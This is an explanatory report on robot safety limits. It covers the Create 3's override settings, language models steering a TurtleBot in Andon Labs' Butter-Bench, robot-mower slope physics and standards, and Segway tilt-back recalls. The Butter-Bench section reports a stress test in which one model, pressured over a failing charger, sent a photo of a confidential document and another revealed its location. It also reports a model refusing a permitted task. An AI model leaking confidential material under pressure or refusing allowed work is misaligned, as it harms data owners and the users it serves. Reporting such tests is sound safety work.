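In its slides, KIPR tells users to choose the most drastic combination of settings. Users change `safety_override` from `none` to `full` and add a line that turns off all the reflexes, after entering a network address and before restarting the robot. The slides include no explanation or warning. A likely reason is that a student's program for driving a set distance fails if a reflex takes over halfway, and a contest robot that reads black markings with its cliff sensors can't work if it treats every dark patch as a drop.

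Changing the setting is still much better than taping foil over the sensors. The cliff sensors still report drops, so a program can respond to them, and the next user can find the change in the settings and reverse it. However, `full` removes the speed cap along with the other protections. Someone who only wants the robot to reverse freely would do better with `backup_only`.

Even under `full`, the robot temporarily turns all its safety features back on whenever it carries out a built-in autonomous behaviour. So two Create 3 robots with identical settings may behave differently at the same staircase, depending on the kind of command that took them there.

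### Butter-Bench

In October 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real workplaces, published *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models controlling a TurtleBot 4. The TurtleBot 4 is a Create 3 with a stereo camera, a laser scanner and a small computer on top. More complicated robots often pair a language model that plans with a second model that turns the plan into joint movements. This wheeled robot doesn't need the second model, so the test measures only the planning.

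In each round the language model received camera pictures and a map with a grid, wrote out its reasoning and picked one action. It could drive a given distance, rotate by a given angle, navigate to a point on the map, take a photo, dock, wait or send a message. The robot carried out the action, taking a picture every second on the way, and the next round began.

Andon Labs divided the job of delivering butter in an office into five tasks. The models had to find packages near the exit, work out which one held the butter, notice that the recipient had left the desk, wait until the recipient confirmed taking the butter, and plan a route in legs of no more than 4 metres. A sixth task was to complete the whole delivery within 15 minutes. Six models attempted each task five times. Three people did the same tasks with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

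The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of 30 runs (five for each of six tasks), or 40 per cent, while the human operators averaged 95 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 had 11 successes, GPT-5 nine, Gemini ER 1.5 (a version that Google trained for robotics) eight, Grok 4 seven and Llama 4 Maverick two. Only one run separates first place from second, so the order at the top means little, but the gap between the models and the human operators is far too large to be chance.

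No model detected that the recipient was missing. On the route task, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded three times out of five, which Sharrock and colleagues attributed to luck. The models kept choosing targets in a straight line, regardless of walls, and repeated failed attempts happened to carry the robot around the corner.

### At the stairs

None of the six tasks scored what a model did at a staircase. The staircase incidents happened unintentionally during testing. Sharrock and colleagues describe what went wrong but don't say how often it happened or name the models involved.

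The models steered the wheeled robot down stairs. After Andon Labs told them that the robot had wheels, they began to avoid stairs. They also often failed to distinguish stairs from ramps or other surfaces. One model tried to warn people about some stairs by moving closer for a photo, but it controlled the movement so poorly that the robot drove off the edge.

Only the drives down the stairs suggest that the model lacked a fact about the robot's body. Mistaking stairs for a ramp is a perception error, and in the photo incident the model had already identified the hazard. It then had to judge a distance from a picture and commit the robot to a movement. In one of the scored runs, GPT-5 drove 20 cm forward to get a better view of some packages. At a staircase, the same movement would be harmless with the edge 50 cm away but would cause a fall with the edge 10 cm away.

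A language model is also too slow to correct such a mistake while the robot is moving. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports that even models that answer without reasoning first make only about 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. In that time, a Create 3 at its capped speed travels between 77 cm and 1.5 metres, though it needs only about 5 cm to brake. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the delay partly to the models' slow thinking and partly to internet speeds. Faster models will shorten it, but for now a language model can keep a robot off the stairs only by having it stop well short of them.

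### Which protections were on

With its default settings, a Create 3 should detect a staircase ahead and move away from it, whatever command it has received. Sharrock and colleagues do not report the value of `safety_override` during their tests or whether the reflexes were active. They also do not give the robot's speed, direction of travel or cliff sensor readings at the moment of a fall.

What the falls show depends on the missing settings. If the protections were on, they failed to trigger, and other people who build on the base need to know why. If they were off, the language model was the only safeguard, and the falls show how poorly a slow controller that misjudges distance works as one. In both cases the models sent the robot towards the stairs, so the incidents are good evidence about the models' planning, but they are not reliable evidence about iRobot's interlocks.

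Reports of such tests would settle the question if they included the safety settings and the hazard messages from the seconds before the fall. The Create 3 already publishes those messages. Andon Labs describes a status check for the battery and the dock but none for cliff signals or the backup limit, so the models may have had to infer from photographs what the base was measuring directly.

### A robot that could not dock

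In an earlier incident with the same set-up, the robot was stranded on a level floor with its battery running down and a malfunctioning charging dock. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, was in control. The first two replies in the log are sensible. They list the failed attempts, give the charge as 19 per cent and recommend that a person check the dock and move the robot closer to it.

The next message in the log repeated the instruction to redock. After more than twenty rounds, the model was producing pages of parody, including a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking. Andon Labs could not reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

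The parody attracted attention, but the earlier replies are more useful to designers of such systems. In them, the model correctly identified the need for human help, but the loop around it kept repeating the task. A rule to stop after the second or third failure and call a person would have fixed the problem, whichever model was in control, and saved some of the remaining charge.

Andon Labs later turned the same situation into a test. The testers let the battery run low, made the charger appear broken to the models and offered to fix it in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have recognised the document as confidential. GPT-5 did not send the picture but revealed the laptop's location.

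### Can a prompt list a robot's limits?

Sharrock and colleagues conclude from the stair incidents that nobody can list every physical constraint in a prompt, the text that instructs the model. They accept that listing them was easy for their own robot but consider it unfeasible for a more complex one. They argue that models need to learn their own limitations, as people do.

Andon Labs' own experience is partly evidence against this. Telling the models that the robot had wheels was enough for them to start avoiding stairs in general, so Andon Labs did not have to forbid the main staircase, the back staircase and the loading ramp separately. Language models contain a lot of knowledge about what wheels can and cannot do, so a prompt can describe the robot's body and leave the model to work out many of the consequences.

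Suppose 20 conditions in a building can each be acceptable or unacceptable to the robot. They form $2^{20}$ combinations, more than a million, but if each condition has its own limit regardless of the others, 20 statements cover them all. The list becomes unmanageable when the limits depend on one another. The Create 3 has a few limits of this kind, since its braking distance may depend on its load, and whether it is allowed to reverse depends on where it has just been. A walking humanoid has many more, since its ability to stop can change within a single step. The claim is therefore weak for a small wheeled robot and much stronger for the complex machines that Sharrock and colleagues had in mind.

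The word "wheeled" also doesn't specify how high a threshold the robot can climb or how steep a ramp it can manage. A designer can add those figures, but the model then has to estimate the height of a threshold from a photo. If the model mistakes a staircase for a ramp, it will apply the wrong rule even if the list is complete.

Listing limits can cause unnecessary refusals as well. The system prompt that Sharrock and colleagues print explains that the robot has no arms but can carry things on its tray. Llama 4 Maverick nevertheless declined to fetch butter because it lacked arms. This resembles a false trip, with a sentence in place of a sensor reading. (The printed prompt does not mention wheels at all, so it is unclear where Andon Labs added that fact and whether the models had it during the scored runs.)

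Berman and colleagues tested knowledge of a robot's body more directly. In one of their simulated tasks, a model had to steer a four-legged robot through walls with gaps of different widths, which required taking the robot's size into account. Across all eleven tasks, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. The models sent speed and direction commands to a separate controller that handled the walking, so a poor score did not come from poor leg control.

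Two errors on a real robot dog came from perception, and a longer list of physical limits would not have helped with either. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin in the camera picture but reasoned that the way was clear because the bin lay to the left of a crosshair. The bin was directly in front of the dog, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast steered the dog towards a table reflected in a glass door, and someone stopped the dog before it hit the glass.

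When Berman and colleagues gave the models a live compass reading, every version they tested improved at navigation, while a depth map laid over the picture made little difference. The models had been losing track of the robot's heading, which the compass gives as a single number. For a robot like the TurtleBot 4, this suggests passing the cliff signals and the backup limit to the model as text. The model would then receive drop measurements directly from a sensor, and the reflex in the base would still act first.

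### Newer models

The Butter-Bench scores are out of date. All six models are more than a year old, and robotics results have changed quickly since. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, which came second on Butter-Bench, could not operate a robot dog on its own and got stuck on connecting to it. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on the tasks that people had completed in that experiment.

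Spatial reasoning has also improved. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw the floor plan of a flat from about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, level with the human result, on a scale where random answers get 0 and a perfect plan gets 1. A model that can draw a flat's layout should be less likely to plan a route through a wall, although drawing a plan without time pressure is easier than tracking its position while moving.

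The most demanding of the recent tests, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), puts language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. It covers ten household and industrial tasks, with ten scored episodes each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. Handling objects was much harder. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry reached the washing machine.

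Comparing these figures with the 40 per cent from Butter-Bench doesn't measure progress, because the robot, the tasks and the surroundings all differ, and a fall in a simulator damages nothing. The navigation task also measured whether the robot disturbed packages, so it doesn't show what the same models would do at the top of a staircase.

The procedure is still relevant to the argument about prompts, because each model had five practice episodes per task before the scored ones and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It could therefore learn what the robot could do and write its own list of limits, as Sharrock and colleagues thought models would have to. A model can learn about stairs by falling down them in a simulator, but a household robot would need that knowledge before its first run, or a base that stops it in time.

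A language model practising on a real machine needs a protective stop outside the model. *DrivingBench*, by Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, had language models steer a real Toyota Corolla through a course of cones, one command at a time, with a human supervisor ready to brake throughout. GPT-6 Astra got 49 per cent of the way on its first attempt and completed the course on its second, in the same chat. Claude Fable 5.1 got 9, 10 and 45 per cent of the way in three attempts.

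## Robot lawn mowers on slopes

A robot lawn mower usually works unattended, with blades spinning under its housing. A lawn steepens gradually, without the definite edge of a staircase, and the steepest slope a mower can manage depends on the grass as well as the machine. The mower's main protection is a tilt sensor, which measures only the mower's own angle, a good predictor of tipping but a poor predictor of sliding.

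### Sliding and tipping

On a slope of angle $\theta$, gravity pulls a mower of mass $m$ downhill with a force of $mg\sin\theta$ and presses it against the ground with $mg\cos\theta$. If $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and grass, the ground can hold the mower back with a force of at most $\mu mg\cos\theta$. The mower slides when the pull exceeds this, which happens when

$$\tan\theta > \mu.$$

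The mass cancels out, so a heavy mower slides at the same angle as a light one with the same grip.

Tipping depends on the mower's shape. Let $h$ be the height of its centre of mass and $a$ the distance from the centre of mass to the line through the downhill wheels, measured along the slope. The mower tips when its centre of mass passes that line, or

$$\tan\theta > \frac{a}{h}.$$

A hypothetical mower whose centre of mass is $h = 12$ cm above the ground and $a = 20$ cm uphill of its lower wheels tips at 59°. If the coefficient of friction $\mu$ is 0.6 on dry grass and 0.4 on wet grass, the mower slides at 31° in dry weather and at 22° after rain. Rain does not change the tipping limit, which depends on $a$ and $h$ but not on friction. However, a sliding mower may roll over below its tipping angle if its lower wheels catch on a root.

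*Stability Constrained Mobile Manipulation Planning on Rough Terrain* (2021) keeps the limits apart in the same way when it plans routes for a robot on hilly ground. It first rules out positions in which the robot could roll over, then adds a traction limit for steep or loose surfaces. It also separates the friction that merely holds the robot in place from the friction left over for changing speed. For a mower braking on its way downhill, the leftover part allows a deceleration of at most

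$$a_{\max} = g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta).$$

On a 20° slope, the mower in the example can decelerate at about 2.2 m/s² on dry grass and 0.33 m/s² on wet grass. From 0.4 m/s, it stops in about 4 cm on dry grass and 24 cm on wet grass. The wet slope provides enough grip to hold the mower still, but very little extra to stop it once it is moving.

These figures assume that all the wheels drive and brake. Many mowers have two driven wheels and one or two free-rolling supports. If the driven wheels carry 70 per cent of the weight, $0.7\mu$ replaces $\mu$, and the sliding limit falls to about 23° on dry grass and 16° on wet grass.

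Driving across the slope also shifts weight onto the downhill wheels. If the hypothetical mower's left and right wheels are 40 cm apart, only 39 per cent of its weight rests on the uphill side on a 20° slope. The uphill wheel loses its grip first, and the mower may then veer off course. For the same reason, *Stability Constrained Mobile Manipulation Planning on Rough Terrain* describes how to plan routes that maximise traction on the weaker side.

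Friction sets only an upper limit on the slope a machine can handle. *Walking on Roofs* (2026) tested a four-legged robot, the Go2, on roof tiles. A rubber foot on a flat part of a tile had a friction coefficient of about 1.14, which corresponds to a maximum angle of 49°. The robot could stand only up to about 28° and often fell when walking at 25°, although its manufacturer claims slopes of up to 40°. Most of the standing failures began when the robot repositioned its legs. A mower has no legs to reposition, so the gap between its friction limit and the slope it can handle may well be smaller. But a mower also has to turn, brake and cross bumps, which a friction measurement doesn't account for.

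### Per cent and degrees

Manufacturers give slopes in degrees or in per cent. A slope in per cent is the height gained divided by the horizontal distance covered, times 100, so

$$p = 100\tan\theta.$$

A 45 per cent slope is about 24°, and a 100 per cent slope is 45°. An owner who reads a mower's 45 per cent limit as 45° would send it up a bank with more than twice the gradient it is rated for.

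The percentage also gives the minimum friction coefficient a mower needs to stand on a slope without sliding. For a 45 per cent slope this is 0.45, so the mower would slide on the wet grass in the example, which has a coefficient of 0.4, even with every wheel braked.

### Four sensors

The international safety standard for robot lawn mowers is IEC 60335-2-107, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The current edition, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021), combines a 2017 text with two amendments. Europe has its own version, EN 50636-2-107. A draft amendment to it, CENELEC's *Sicherheit elektrischer Geräte für den Hausgebrauch und ähnliche Zwecke* (2026), defines four sensors. A tilt sensor responds when the machine reaches a preset angle, a lift sensor when someone lifts it off the ground, an obstruction sensor when it meets a person or an object, and a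 rollover sensor when it is upside down.

Two amendments determine what each sensor has to stop. They are IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020) and the European amendment, which the Slovenian standards body SIST publishes as *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021).

| Sensor | Effect on the wheels | Effect on the blades |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | Drive stops; the mower may then move away in a different direction | Stop within 2 seconds and stay still during any recovery |
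| Lift | Same as for tilt | Same as for tilt |
| Obstruction | Drive stops in that direction, then the mower moves away | Stop if the mower is not clear after 3 seconds |
| Rollover | Drive cannot start | Cannot start |

When a mower hits an obstacle, such as a foot, its drive has to stop before the blades can reach the place where the front edge first touched it. SIST gives the time allowed as $t = D/v$, where $D$ is the distance from the front edge to the nearest point the blade tips reach and $v$ is the speed. A mower with 16 cm between edge and blades, travelling at 0.4 m/s, has 0.4 seconds to stop. The same text limits the energy of a collision to 5 joules, which a 10 kg mower reaches at 1 m/s.

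None of the four sensors measures grip. In the example, the tilt sensor trips at 24°, which is 35 degrees below the angle at which the mower would tip but two degrees above the angle at which it would start to slide on wet grass. A mower sliding down a 20° bank stays tilted at 20°, so the tilt sensor does not trip. Some mowers have a rain sensor that sends them back to the charging station, but the sensor may not respond to dew.

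The European rules allow a mower in automatic mode to cross the edge of its working area by no more than its own length. A mower that slides could go further even with its wheels stopped, so an owner with a pond or road at the foot of a slope should set the boundary well above it.

### What happens at the limit

AL-KO, a maker of garden machinery, sets the tilt limit of its Robolinho 500 at 24° (45 per cent), both in the direction of travel and sideways. When the mower reaches the limit, it turns or changes direction, so a steep patch need not stop it. Lifting it by the housing switches off the drive and stops the blades. After a safety sensor has switched the mower off, it does not restart until somebody deals with the cause and acknowledges the error message on the display.

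Honda's HRM300 responds to tilt in three stages. At 25° the mower drives off the slope. At 35° it stops both the blades and the wheels until somebody moves it to level ground and enters a PIN. At 55°, or upside down, it also sounds an alarm.

According to *Is the Robot Lawn Mower capable of maneuvering on slopes* (2025), from the vacuum maker eufy, the company's E15 and E18 mowers can handle slopes of under 18° and give a spoken alert when the tilt is too great. After an alert, eufy advises the owner to put the mower on level ground, check whether the error persists and mark the steep part as a no-go zone in the app. The owner then has to mow that part by hand, just as a black rug behind a virtual barrier has to be cleaned by hand.

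| Angle | Per cent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18° | 32 | Upper limit for eufy's E15 and E18 |
| 24° | 45 | AL-KO's mower turns or changes direction |
| 25° | 47 | Honda's mower drives off the slope |
| 35° | 70 | Honda's mower stops and needs a PIN |
| 55° | 143 | Honda's mower also sounds an alarm |

### Holes in the lawn

A tilt sensor measures the angle of the mower, which equals the angle of the lawn only if the lawn is smooth. Suppose a mower with wheels 40 cm apart is crossing a 20° slope and its downhill wheel drops into a hole 3.5 cm deep. The hole adds

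$$\arcsin\frac{3.5}{40} \approx 5^\circ,$$

so the mower leans at 25° and passes a 24° limit, on a slope that is four degrees below it.

The mower's total tilt depends on which way the hole tips it. Under the uphill wheel, the same hole would reduce the lean to 15°. If the hole tips the mower forwards while the slope tips it sideways, the combined angle is about 20.6°, because tilts at right angles do not add directly. A mower that crosses the same hole on different headings may therefore trip its tilt sensor on some passes and not others, which probably puzzles an owner who checks the spot and finds ordinary lawn.

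With a trip at 24°, the steepest slope the mower can cross without tripping depends on the deepest hole it is likely to meet:

| Hole depth | Added tilt | Usable slope | In per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 24.0° | 45 |
| 1 cm | 1.4° | 22.6° | 42 |
| 2 cm | 2.9° | 21.1° | 39 |
| 3.5 cm | 5.0° | 19.0° | 34 |
| 5 cm | 7.2° | 16.8° | 30 |

On rough ground, the usable slope is several degrees lower than the trip angle. An owner who measures a bank at 22° with a phone and buys a mower with a 24° limit may find it keeps turning back or stopping.

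Sudden movements can also cause false tilt readings. Many tilt sensors are accelerometers, which measure the direction of gravity but also respond when the mower speeds up or brakes. Braking at 1 m/s² shifts the reading by almost 6° on level ground. Averaging the signal over about a second removes most of these errors but slows the response when the mower really is tipping. Some mowers also react to abrupt changes of gradient. They climb a 40 per cent slope that builds up over more than a metre but turn back if the ground suddenly rises by more than 25 per cent.

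### Why a trip may need a person

Raising one side of a 40 cm wide mower by 16 cm tilts it to 24°. A tilt sensor gives the same reading on a 24° bank as it does when a child lifts one edge that far. When the reading returns to normal, the mower may have left the slope, or the child may have let go and still have a hand near the blades. A latched trip therefore keeps the blades stopped until somebody has checked the mower.

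A mower that somebody picks up and puts down elsewhere loses track of its surroundings, as the Create 3 does. The European rules partly cover this. If the mower stops receiving a signal it needs to recognise its working area, it may travel no more than 1 metre and its blades must stop within 5 seconds. If somebody puts it down outside the area, it must not operate more than 1 metre from the boundary unless a person is steering it.

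The restart rules get stricter as there is less reason to trust the mower. After someone presses the stop button, SIST requires either two separate actions, a code of at least four characters, or a series of key presses before the mower runs again. In tests with a simulated electronic fault, the blades may take up to twice the normal time to stop, but then only a person may restart them, and only once. If the blades are still turning slowly after that time, the tester repeats the test. A mower that fails again must disable its blades until a qualified technician repairs it.

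Some of the most detailed tests are meant to protect children. The 2017 edition introduced a test with a model of a standing child's foot, and IEC's 2020 amendment added one for a kneeling child. In the newer test, the mower runs with its blades on while the tester places a model foot in its path, toe first, in up to ten positions. The foot stays there until the mower has moved away completely, 20 seconds have passed, or the mower has stopped and needs a manual reset. The turning blades must never touch the foot. A mower can pass either by moving away or by stopping until someone resets it.

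Under the 2020 amendment, once someone has turned a rolled-over mower upright, its wheels and blades may start only after the standard's restart procedure.

### The dispute over the lift sensor

The UK committee voted against the European standard that BSI published as *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015). According to the foreword to the British edition, the committee considered the 60° angle at which the lift sensor operates "excessive", but BSI had to publish the standard because it is a member of CENELEC, the European committee that issues it. The amended edition, BSI (2018), repeats the objection.

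The foreword does not give the committee's reasoning. The figure may mean that someone can raise one side of the mower to 60° before the lift sensor has to respond. If so, the edge of a 40 cm wide mower would by then be about 35 cm off the ground, a child could easily get a hand or foot under it, and the committee had a strong case. A 60° slope is 173 per cent, far steeper than any of the mowers above can climb, so a considerably lower angle would not cause false trips on a lawn.

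One argument for the standard is that the tilt sensor acts before the lift sensor. Honda's mower stops its blades at 35°, when the edge of a 40 cm wide machine would be about 23 cm off the ground. The lift sensor is then a backup, but only if the tilt limit is low, and manufacturers who want to advertise that their mowers can handle steep slopes have a reason to set it high.

The objection concerns a text based on the first IEC edition, from 2012. The 2017 edition revised the sensor requirements, so the 60° figure may not apply to mowers built to the current international standard. In Europe, the 2021 amendment introduced the main changes from the 2017 edition and its first amendment. According to nlfnorm.cz's *Information system Product regulation*, a Czech database of product rules, manufacturers could use the version without the 2021 amendment only until 11 October 2023.

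IEC's *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026), a draft standard for robot mowers, may replace the present one. It covers machines of up to 250 volts, compared with 75 volts in the present standard. When the blades stop would matter more on larger and more powerful mowers.

### Injuries and recalls

*Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries* reports that mowers of all kinds injure about 10,000 children a year, with amputations in 5 per cent of cases. About a quarter of the injured children are under five. Most of what is known about these accidents comes from mowers controlled by a person, so the figures can't be used to estimate the risk from a robot. A robot mower usually has smaller blades, but it also runs without anyone there to notice a toddler.

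Robot mowers have had faults in the functions that the standard covers. In 2008 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about 530 LawnBott mowers. According to CPSC (2008), the blades kept rotating when somebody lifted the mower, and a gap at the side could let a foot reach them. Lifting the mower should have triggered a safety stop, but no sensor would fix the gap.

Two later recalls concerned fire hazards instead. CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022) covered about 1,400 mowers whose batteries could overheat. CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) covered about 2,700 docking stations whose circuit boards could short-circuit when damp. Recalls reflect defects that a company or regulator has identified, so they are a poor measure of how often mowers slide,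 tip or get stuck.

The evidence about small animals is better. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* tested 18 robot mowers on dead hedgehogs and found that some encounters could injure or kill, depending on the model. In some trials with juveniles, the mower did not detect the animal. The study did not measure how often mowers meet live hedgehogs or how the animals react. But it shows that an obstruction sensor can miss a small, soft body, which matters for a mower that backs away from a slope with its blades running.

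### Latching or recovering

Latching makes most sense when somebody may have touched the mower, and the worst result is usually uncut grass. A mower standing on a lawn with its blades off is safe as long as it doesn't slide.

If the mower gets stuck in a hole on the first day of its owner's two-week absence, the whole lawn can go uncut until the owner returns. An owner who is at home has to walk onto a steep and possibly wet bank to fetch the machine, and may have to do it again the next day because the hole is still there.

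Much of this conflict disappears if a tilt or lift trip stops the blades, which can injure a child's hand, but still lets the mower drive off the slope. The European text allows a mower to move away after such a trip if its blades stay still. It also allows the blades to restart without a manual reset, after a start-up procedure that includes an indication that they are about to run.

A sensible self-recovery routine would run only when a tilt develops while the mower is driving and the lift sensor gives no signal. The mower would stop its blades and slowly retrace its path. If it were still tilted too far after one or two attempts, it would alert the owner and stay off until manually reset. The limit on attempts matters most on wet grass, where spinning wheels dig into the turf and may start a slide.

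Husqvarna's mowers already use a similar sequence to protect small animals. They leave the charging station with their blades off and drive for five seconds before cutting, so that any animals sheltering underneath can get away. In 2026 the company also introduced cameras that let its mowers recognise and avoid objects such as hedgehogs. A camera could help a recovering mower check for a person nearby, but a view of the lawn ahead would not show a hand under the housing.

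Honda's staged response comes closest to this among the mowers described here. On the 20° slope from the earlier example, a 3.5 cm hole would make the HRM300 drive away, and only a hole more than 10 cm deep would tilt it to 35° and latch it. But Honda says only that the mower leaves the slope in the first stage, and doesn't say whether its blades stop. If they keep turning, only the lift sensor protects a child who raises one side to 30°.

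## Self-balancing boards and scooters at their power limit

A mower that switches itself off on a lawn usually stays where it is, but the rider of a self-balancing board falls if the motor switches off, because the motor keeps the rider upright. This is true of both the Segway, a two-wheeled platform with a handlebar, and the Onewheel, a skateboard with a single wheel between the rider's feet. Their makers therefore can't use a protective stop when the motor nears its power limit. They warn the rider instead, and the usual warning uses some of the power the motor has left.

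### The inverted pendulum

A standing rider is roughly an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a rod that pivots at its lower end. Let $\ell$ be the height of the weight above the ground and $\theta$ a small lean from the vertical. If the wheel rolls on at constant speed, the lean grows according to

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{\ell}\,\theta,$$

so the fall speeds up as the rider leans further. The time constant is $\tau=\sqrt{\ell/g}$, or 0.32 seconds for a height of 1 m, which is about right for an adult. A lean that starts from rest at $\theta_0$ grows as

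$$\theta(t)=\theta_0\cosh\frac{t}{\tau}.$$

An uncorrected lean becomes ten times as large after $2.99\,\tau$, so it grows from 2° to 20° in about one second. Most of that growth comes late, as the lean is still only 5° after half a second.

To catch the rider, the motor has to speed up the wheel to move it back under their weight. An acceleration of $a=g\tan\theta$ holds a lean of $\theta$ constant, and bringing the rider upright takes more. Holding a 2° lean takes 0.34 m/s², and a 20° lean takes 3.6 m/s². A motor that can add only 1 m/s² cannot hold more than about 6°, and an uncorrected 2° lean passes that angle in 0.55 seconds. The motor has to act even sooner, because by then the rider is already falling.

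In *Speed limiting for a balancing transporter accounting for variations in system capability*, a patent later assigned to Segway, Morrell and Robinson contrast self-balancing machines with cars. A car is stable on its wheels, so it can drive at its top speed without falling over. A balancing machine has to accelerate to catch a forward lean, which it can't do when its motor is already at top speed, so its highest safe speed is lower than that.

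### Spare acceleration

An electric motor pushes less as it spins faster, because its rotation generates a voltage that opposes the battery. In the simplest model, the push at the ground falls in a straight line from $F_0$ at standstill to zero at some speed $v_0$. Subtracting the drag $F_d$ and the pull of a hill of angle $\alpha$ leaves a spare acceleration of

$$a_s=\frac{F_0\left(1-\dfrac{v}{v_0}\right)-F_d-mg\sin\alpha}{m}.$$

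In this invented example, the rider and machine together have a mass of 90 kg, with $F_0=600$ N, $v_0=10$ m/s and 30 N of drag. We also assume that the battery's voltage is a fifth lower near the end of its charge, which lowers both $F_0$ and $v_0$ by a fifth. The angles in brackets are the largest forward lean the motor can hold.

| Battery | Ground | Spare at 5 m/s | Spare at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
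| Full | Level | 3.0 m/s² (17°) | 2.3 m/s² (13°) |
| Full | 10 per cent uphill | 2.0 m/s² (12°) | 1.4 m/s² (8°) |
| Low | Level | 1.7 m/s² (10°) | 1.0 m/s² (6°) |
| Low | 10 per cent uphill | 0.7 m/s² (4°) | almost none |

The slope uses up the board's power long before the tyre loses its grip, as a mower's might. Each of the three changes in the table is modest, but together they use up the whole reserve when a rider goes 1 m/s faster up a gentle ramp near the end of the charge. The board may still feel normal until the rider next leans slightly forward.

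A real battery makes this worse because its voltage sags when the motor draws a large current, just when the rider needs a strong push. Morrell and Robinson propose tracking the sag while the machine is moving. Their controller repeatedly measures the battery's voltage and current. It uses these measurements, giving recent ones more weight, to estimate the battery's internal resistance and the voltage it would have with nothing connected. From these two estimates and the average motor current, the controller calculates a maximum speed for that moment.

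*Speed limiting in electric vehicles* (Stevens and Robinson, 2011), a later Segway patent, also accounts for the ground surface. The controller it describes compares the average torque in steady travel with the torque during acceleration or braking on the same surface, and sets the speed accordingly. In principle, the two patents together cover all the conditions in the table, though a patent doesn't show what any machine on sale does.

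### Tilt-back

A car can enforce a speed limit by refusing to accelerate. A balancing machine that did this under a forward-leaning rider would drop the rider on the ground, so it has to get the rider to lean back. This is tilt-back. The controller normally aims for a certain pitch, the forward or backward angle of the platform, and near the limit it adds a correction that raises the front. Morrell and Robinson build the correction from three parts, which in their simplest form are

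$$\Delta = k_p(v-v_i)+k_d\,\dot v+I_n,\qquad I_n=I_{n-1}+k_i(v-v_{\max}).$$

The first part grows as the speed $v$ rises further above an intervention speed $v_i$. The second responds to acceleration, so a rider who speeds up quickly gets a stronger correction. The third accumulates while the machine stays above its speed limit $v_{\max}$, so a rider who resists feels the platform keep tilting further back.

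The machine leans the rider back by moving its wheels ahead of the rider's weight. With the weight 1 m above the ground, a backward lean of 5° puts the wheels about 9 cm ahead. To do this in half a second, the wheels must briefly run about 0.3 m/s faster before the machine can slow down. Taking a full second reduces the extra speed to about 0.1 m/s. A firm, quick warning therefore requires more extra speed than a gentle one, as well as a burst of torque.

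A third patent, *Personal mobility vehicles and methods*, defines the balancing margin as the difference between the highest speed at which the machine can still balance and its present speed, and triggers an alarm when the margin gets too small. A tilt-back alarm has to start while the margin still covers the extra speed that the tilt requires, whereas a loudspeaker alarm would use almost none of the margin.

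Morrell and Robinson also allow for shutting down the drive when the controller can't maintain a specified torque margin. For a vacuum or a mower, that would be an ordinary protective stop, but a rider at speed would fall, as a walking robot may in an emergency stop. The shutdown therefore makes sense only when the machine is moving slowly enough for the rider to step off.

### Two Segway recalls

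The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced the first recall, of about 6,000 Segways, on 26 September 2003. Some machines might not deliver enough power to keep the rider up, particularly when the batteries were nearly out of charge. This could happen if the rider sped up abruptly, hit an obstacle or kept riding after a low-battery alert (CPSC, 2003). Segway had three reports of falls that might be related, including one in which a rider needed stitches for a head injury.

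Abrupt acceleration and hitting an obstacle both demand a large push at once, so a warning can hardly come in time. In the remaining case, the rider had been warned and kept riding. Either the warning came too late for the rider to finish the trip, or the rider took it as a reminder to charge the machine later. Drivers can treat a petrol gauge that way because a car that runs out of fuel just rolls to a halt.

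The remedy was a free software upgrade. Morrell and Robinson had applied for their patent on 23 September 2003, three days before the recall, so the upgrade may well have used some of their method, but CPSC's notice doesn't describe what it changed. Software can make better use of a low battery but can't add charge to it, and the notice reminds riders that proper riding technique remained essential after the upgrade.

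Three years later, CPSC's *Segway Inc. Announces Recall to Repair Segway® Personal Transporters* (2006) covered about 23,500 machines with a fault linked to the tilt-back warning. If the speed limiter had tilted a machine back and the rider stepped off and on again within a short time, the wheels could unexpectedly drive backwards. Segway had received six reports, with injuries to the head and wrist. The remedy was again a software upgrade.

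CPSC doesn't explain the fault. The limiter may have kept part of its correction after the rider stepped off, but this is only a guess. The accumulating term $I_n$ in the patent would carry over in this way if nothing reset it, and the machine would then keep applying a slowdown from a ride that had ended. The Create 3 deals with a similar problem by clearing its record of safe ground after somebody lifts it. Whatever the cause, a rider who obeyed the warning, slowed down and got off could fall when getting back on.

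Nine reports across both recalls are too few to calculate how often riders fell, and owners who weren't hurt had little reason to report anything.

### The Onewheel recall

Future Motion, of Santa Cruz, California, has sold the Onewheel since 2014. The board's tilt-back is called pushback. *Onewheel Class Action Says Pushback ‘Defect’ Can Cause Board to Nosedive* describes it as physical resistance that warns of excessive speed, low battery power and other dangerous situations. If the motor can't hold up the front of the board, the nose hits the ground and throws the rider forward, which riders call a nosedive.

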